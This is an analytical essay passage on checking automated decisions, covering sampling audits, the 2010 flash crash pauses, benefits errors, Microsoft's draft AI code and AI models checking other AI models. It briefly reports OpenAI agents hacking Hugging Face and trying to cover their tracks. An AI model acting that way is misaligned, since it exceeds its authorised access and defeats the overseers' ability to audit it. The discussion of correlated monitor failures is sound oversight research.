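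Checking a sample of decisions afterwards shortens the time until somebody notices a fault, but less so when the fault is rare. At the agency that makes 50,000 decisions a day, reviewers can properly check 1,400. If a software fault wrongly took payments away from five claimants a day, a random sample of 1,400 would include one of those cases about once a week. Drawing the whole sample from the 5,000 daily decisions that went against claimants would raise the expected number to one or two a day. The reviewers would still have to recognise that the cases had something in common.

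Reviewers also need records to check. When Microsoft (2026) announced a transparency initiative with more than 40 organisations, it said that organisations often cannot reconstruct what an AI model did between a request and its outcome. Microsoft sells products meant to help with this, so it has an interest in describing the problem, but auditors will still learn little from a sample if they can see only the results.

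### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automatic stops come closest to replacing a supervisor, and financial markets have the most experience with them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent down on the day.

In the regulators' account, at 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, to hedge its other investments. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first wave of selling for about nine minutes, then spent the next three selling what they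 had bought. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), sellers with longer-term aims had sold 30,000 more contracts than buyers of the same kind had bought. At 2:45:28 a mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program went on selling until 2:51, as prices rose.

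No human could have judged the trades one by one. The exchange's mechanism paused trading for five seconds, without assessing the trades or the contracts' value, and this gave other people and programs time to decide that the contracts were cheap. One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. But the pause is a good explanation, because SEC (2010) slides date the rebound to it and the heavy seller was still selling when prices turned.

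However, the pause covered only one market. At about 2:45, buyers were also disappearing from the markets in individual shares, which had no such mechanism. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The selling program also had a limit, but its designers tied its speed to the market's trading volume, which its own sales helped push up. A benefits office could easily make the same mistake. If it lets a fraud program flag the riskiest 5 per cent of claims, the program will flag twice as many people when a recession doubles the number of claimants, just as the office has the least time to check them. A cap protects people only if it is a fixed number or depends on how many cases the staff can check.

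American regulators responded within weeks by introducing pauses for individual shares. From 2013 they replaced these with a system that blocks trades outside a moving band of prices and halts trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of the band. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, and made brokers check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke.

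The new rules have had mixed results. In March 2020 the whole-market halt was triggered on four days, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But on 24 August 2015 the rules for single shares caused nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in funds that hold other shares, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of its holdings were halted.

### Why prices are easier to guard than rights

An exchange watches one number, which everybody can see at once. But a wrongly stopped benefit looks the same on a screen as a rightly stopped one, and the claimant may be the only person who knows the fact that distinguishes them.

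An office can still watch substitute measures such as the number of payments stopped each day, calls to the helpline, or successful objections. HMRC eventually found that 59 per cent of the child benefit claims it had suspended were eligible. If staff had investigated the first 200 suspensions immediately, with orders to stop if more than a fifth proved wrong, the operation would almost certainly have ended long before it reached 23,794 suspensions. Such a rule is crude, as is the exchange's, and it would miss a system whose overall error rate is acceptable but whose errors fall on one group. To catch that, the office needs a separate trigger for each group, which again protects only the groups that somebody thought of.

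Stopping a market for five seconds does little harm, but stopping a benefits system leaves people without money. Designers therefore have to choose what happens while a system is stopped. A benefits system should usually keep paying existing claims, and a weapon that targets people should hold fire. A ship's missile defence has no safe default, because the crew may die if the gun stops and an airliner may be hit if it keeps firing.

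The trading pause in 2010 worked because thousands of traders were watching and could profit by coming back. Nobody profits from noticing that a benefits office has wronged a school cook, so the office has to pay someone to look for such cases.

### Writing rights into a system

Designers could also try to make a system respect rights as it works, so that fewer mistakes reach the stops. Some rights translate quite well into rules that a program can follow, such as never using nationality, never stopping a payment before the notice period ends, or never leaving a household below a fixed income.

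Proportionality is much harder, because it requires weighing the reasons in each case. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has written this weighing as a formula. In a simplified version, which treats the right and the public interest as equally important in the abstract:

W = (I₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × R₂)

Here I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the public interest would suffer without the measure. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the factual assumptions behind I₁ and I₂ are. Each is 1 if the assumptions are certain, ½ if they are plausible, and can be as low as ¼. If W is above 1, the right prevails.

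Suppose the city suspects fraud by the woman who left her husband. It regards fraud as serious (4) but its suspicion as plausible (½). Losing her rent money is serious (4) and certain (1). W is then 4 / 2 = 2, so the city should keep paying. But a program might grade her loss as light (1) because the records still show a joint account with savings in it. W would then be ½, and the payments would stop. The program's division is correct, but its grade for her loss is wrong because her husband controls the account.

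A rule can capture the structure of proportionality, but assigning the grades still takes judgement. A model trained on past decisions could learn the officials' prejudices along with their way of grading, and it would have few examples of people in her position. Today's language models can do better. They can read her letter, ask why she moved, and produce a weighing of reasons that a judge might be glad to have written. It is hard to test whether they do this reliably, because a weighing of reasons has no equivalent of the biopsy that confirms a diagnosis. It can only be checked against other people's judgement, and judges disagree.

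Assessing cases one at a time also misses their combined effect. A police officer who recognises a face in a crowd hardly interferes with anyone's privacy. Cameras that recognise every face in the city do interfere with privacy, but a program that assessed each recognition separately could approve them all. Shany suggests that people may need stronger reasons to let AI do a task than to let a person do it, partly because of this difference in scope, speed and scale. A designer who wanted to apply that stricter standard would find little guidance in international documents on AI. Shany observes that most of them are either very abstract or very technical, and that the technical ones seldom use the language of universal human rights.

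### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page attempt to write priorities into its own models, the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The most thorough account, Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), describes a hierarchy. The code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation running the model), then the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can switch off two sets of rules:

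- Absolute constraints forbid help with such things as weapons of mass destruction, persecution, and unlawful or mass surveillance of civilians.
- Human control requirements say that a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within its authorised task, use no more access than it needs, and leave its traces visible to auditors.

Outside these fixed rules, models are to weigh the likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility of harm against the drawbacks of refusing a legitimate request. A model that cannot finish a task without breaking the code must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

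Every stop described so far depends on the system obeying it, so it is much less useful on a system that may work around it. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, in The Indian Express, reports that in July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks.

Human control does not guarantee human rights. When a claimant types a question into a ministry's benefits assistant, she is the user and the ministry is the operator, so the ministry's policies outrank her wishes. If those policies are unfair but do not amount to persecution, an obedient model will carry them out. Microsoft also accepts that some organisations in public safety and national security may need abilities that it does not offer through ordinary settings, and these are fields in which a state can do people the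 most serious harm. Failing a task does not always protect people either, because the task may be to pay someone's rent.

It is also unclear how well Microsoft can test for any of this. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists some of the trials, which cover 15 basic behaviours. One checks whether a model stops a file transfer on request without also undoing completed steps unasked. Another checks whether it declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Both behaviours look testable, but Microsoft concedes that the 15 behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing. It asked the public whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate. The company has not yet trained any model on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so there is no evidence of whether models would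 follow it.

### Machines that check machines

Fixed stops catch crude failures and reviewers are slow, so many engineers conclude that only another machine can check a fast machine's individual decisions. This can work. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, programs searched software for security flaws with no human help allowed. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, along with 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 a task (Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*).

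Each checker can be simpler than what it checks, which weakens the old objection that every checker needs another checker. For example, a program that confirms that a notice letter was sent 30 days before each payment stopped is short enough for an auditor to read in full, so the chain can end there. The chain is harder to end when the checker is a large model asked whether a decision was fair, because the model is as obscure as the system it checks.

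Shared errors are a bigger problem. People tend to multiply the two machines' failure rates, as if a checker that misses one mistake in ten would let through a tenth of the mistakes. Ghanem gives the correct formula. If b is the probability that the first system errs in a given case, and t the probability that the checker would miss the error, then:

share of errors that escape = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

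The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one machine are also hard for the other. This can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Of 50,000 claimants, 2,500 have unusual lives. The software makes mistakes on 500 of them, and the checker misses 400 of those mistakes. Among the other 47,500 claimants, the software makes 475 mistakes and the checker misses 24. In total, the checker misses 424 wrong decisions.

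| | Claims | Wrong decisions | Missed by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual circumstances | 2,500 | 500 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 47,500 | 475 | 24 |
| Total | 50,000 | 975 | 424 |

If the agency tested its checker by planting mistakes evenly across the files, the checker would miss fewer than 9 per cent of them. Multiplying the two machines' average error rates, the agency would expect about 86 wrong decisions to go uncaught. The true number is about five times as high, and nearly all of the people affected have circumstances that both machines handle badly.

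Recent research suggests that such overlap is common among AI models. Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and argue that this undermines the use of models to oversee one another. In two studies from 2026, AI agents wrote separate versions of the same program, and the versions often failed together. Earlier research showed that models asked to judge pieces of text favour their own. Buying the checker from a different company helps less than it seems to, because companies train their models on much the same public data. Microsoft introduced this sort of overlap when it used one of its own models to write the sample conversations in the appendix to its code.

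Most of this evidence concerns software and test questions, not decisions about benefits or bail. Ghanem adds that nobody has yet measured whether models from the same family fail together when they build, defend and attack a system. People working independently also make the same mistakes. In a 1980s experiment, 27 programmers or teams working separately wrote programs that failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

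A mathematical proof or a fixed rule about notice periods is a more independent checker than another trained model because it does not share a trained model's blind spots, though it covers only what somebody could state exactly. No checker helps if the instructions themselves are wrong. Robodebt's averaging was sound arithmetic, and a flawless machine comparing each notice with the official method would have passed them all. Ghanem therefore leaves it to people to decide what the system is supposed to do, to be accountable for it, and to have the power to halt it when every internal check may have failed.

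### The power of the people who set the limits

Critics of limits set in advance object that they move power from officials who meet claimants to designers who never do, because the designers choose the cap, the trigger and the grades for the formula. A bad threshold affects claimants across the country on the same day, not just those handled by one caseworker with bad judgement.

Defenders of such limits can reply that the designers are few enough to name and question. A tribunal can ask one manager why she set the trigger at a fifth, but it could not have questioned every hurried clerk who approved a suspension. Designers also choose the limits before any harm occurs, when there is time to argue about them, and a correction reaches everyone as fast as the mistake did.

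This seems the better argument, but only where the choices are public and someone outside can challenge them. SyRI's designers chose its indicators in advance, but the Dutch state kept them secret. Microsoft has published its draft, put its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, forward to defend it, and taken comments for six weeks. A claimant harmed by one of its models still cannot make the company change a rule. Shany notes that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies and tend not to provide an independent body to hear complaints.

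Some limits are more political than others. Engineers can decide how long a program waits before retrying a failed payment, but a legislature, or a minister who answers to one, should decide how many innocent families may lose their income so that the state catches one fraudster. The danger is that engineers will make that decision by default, because the software cannot run until someone enters a number.
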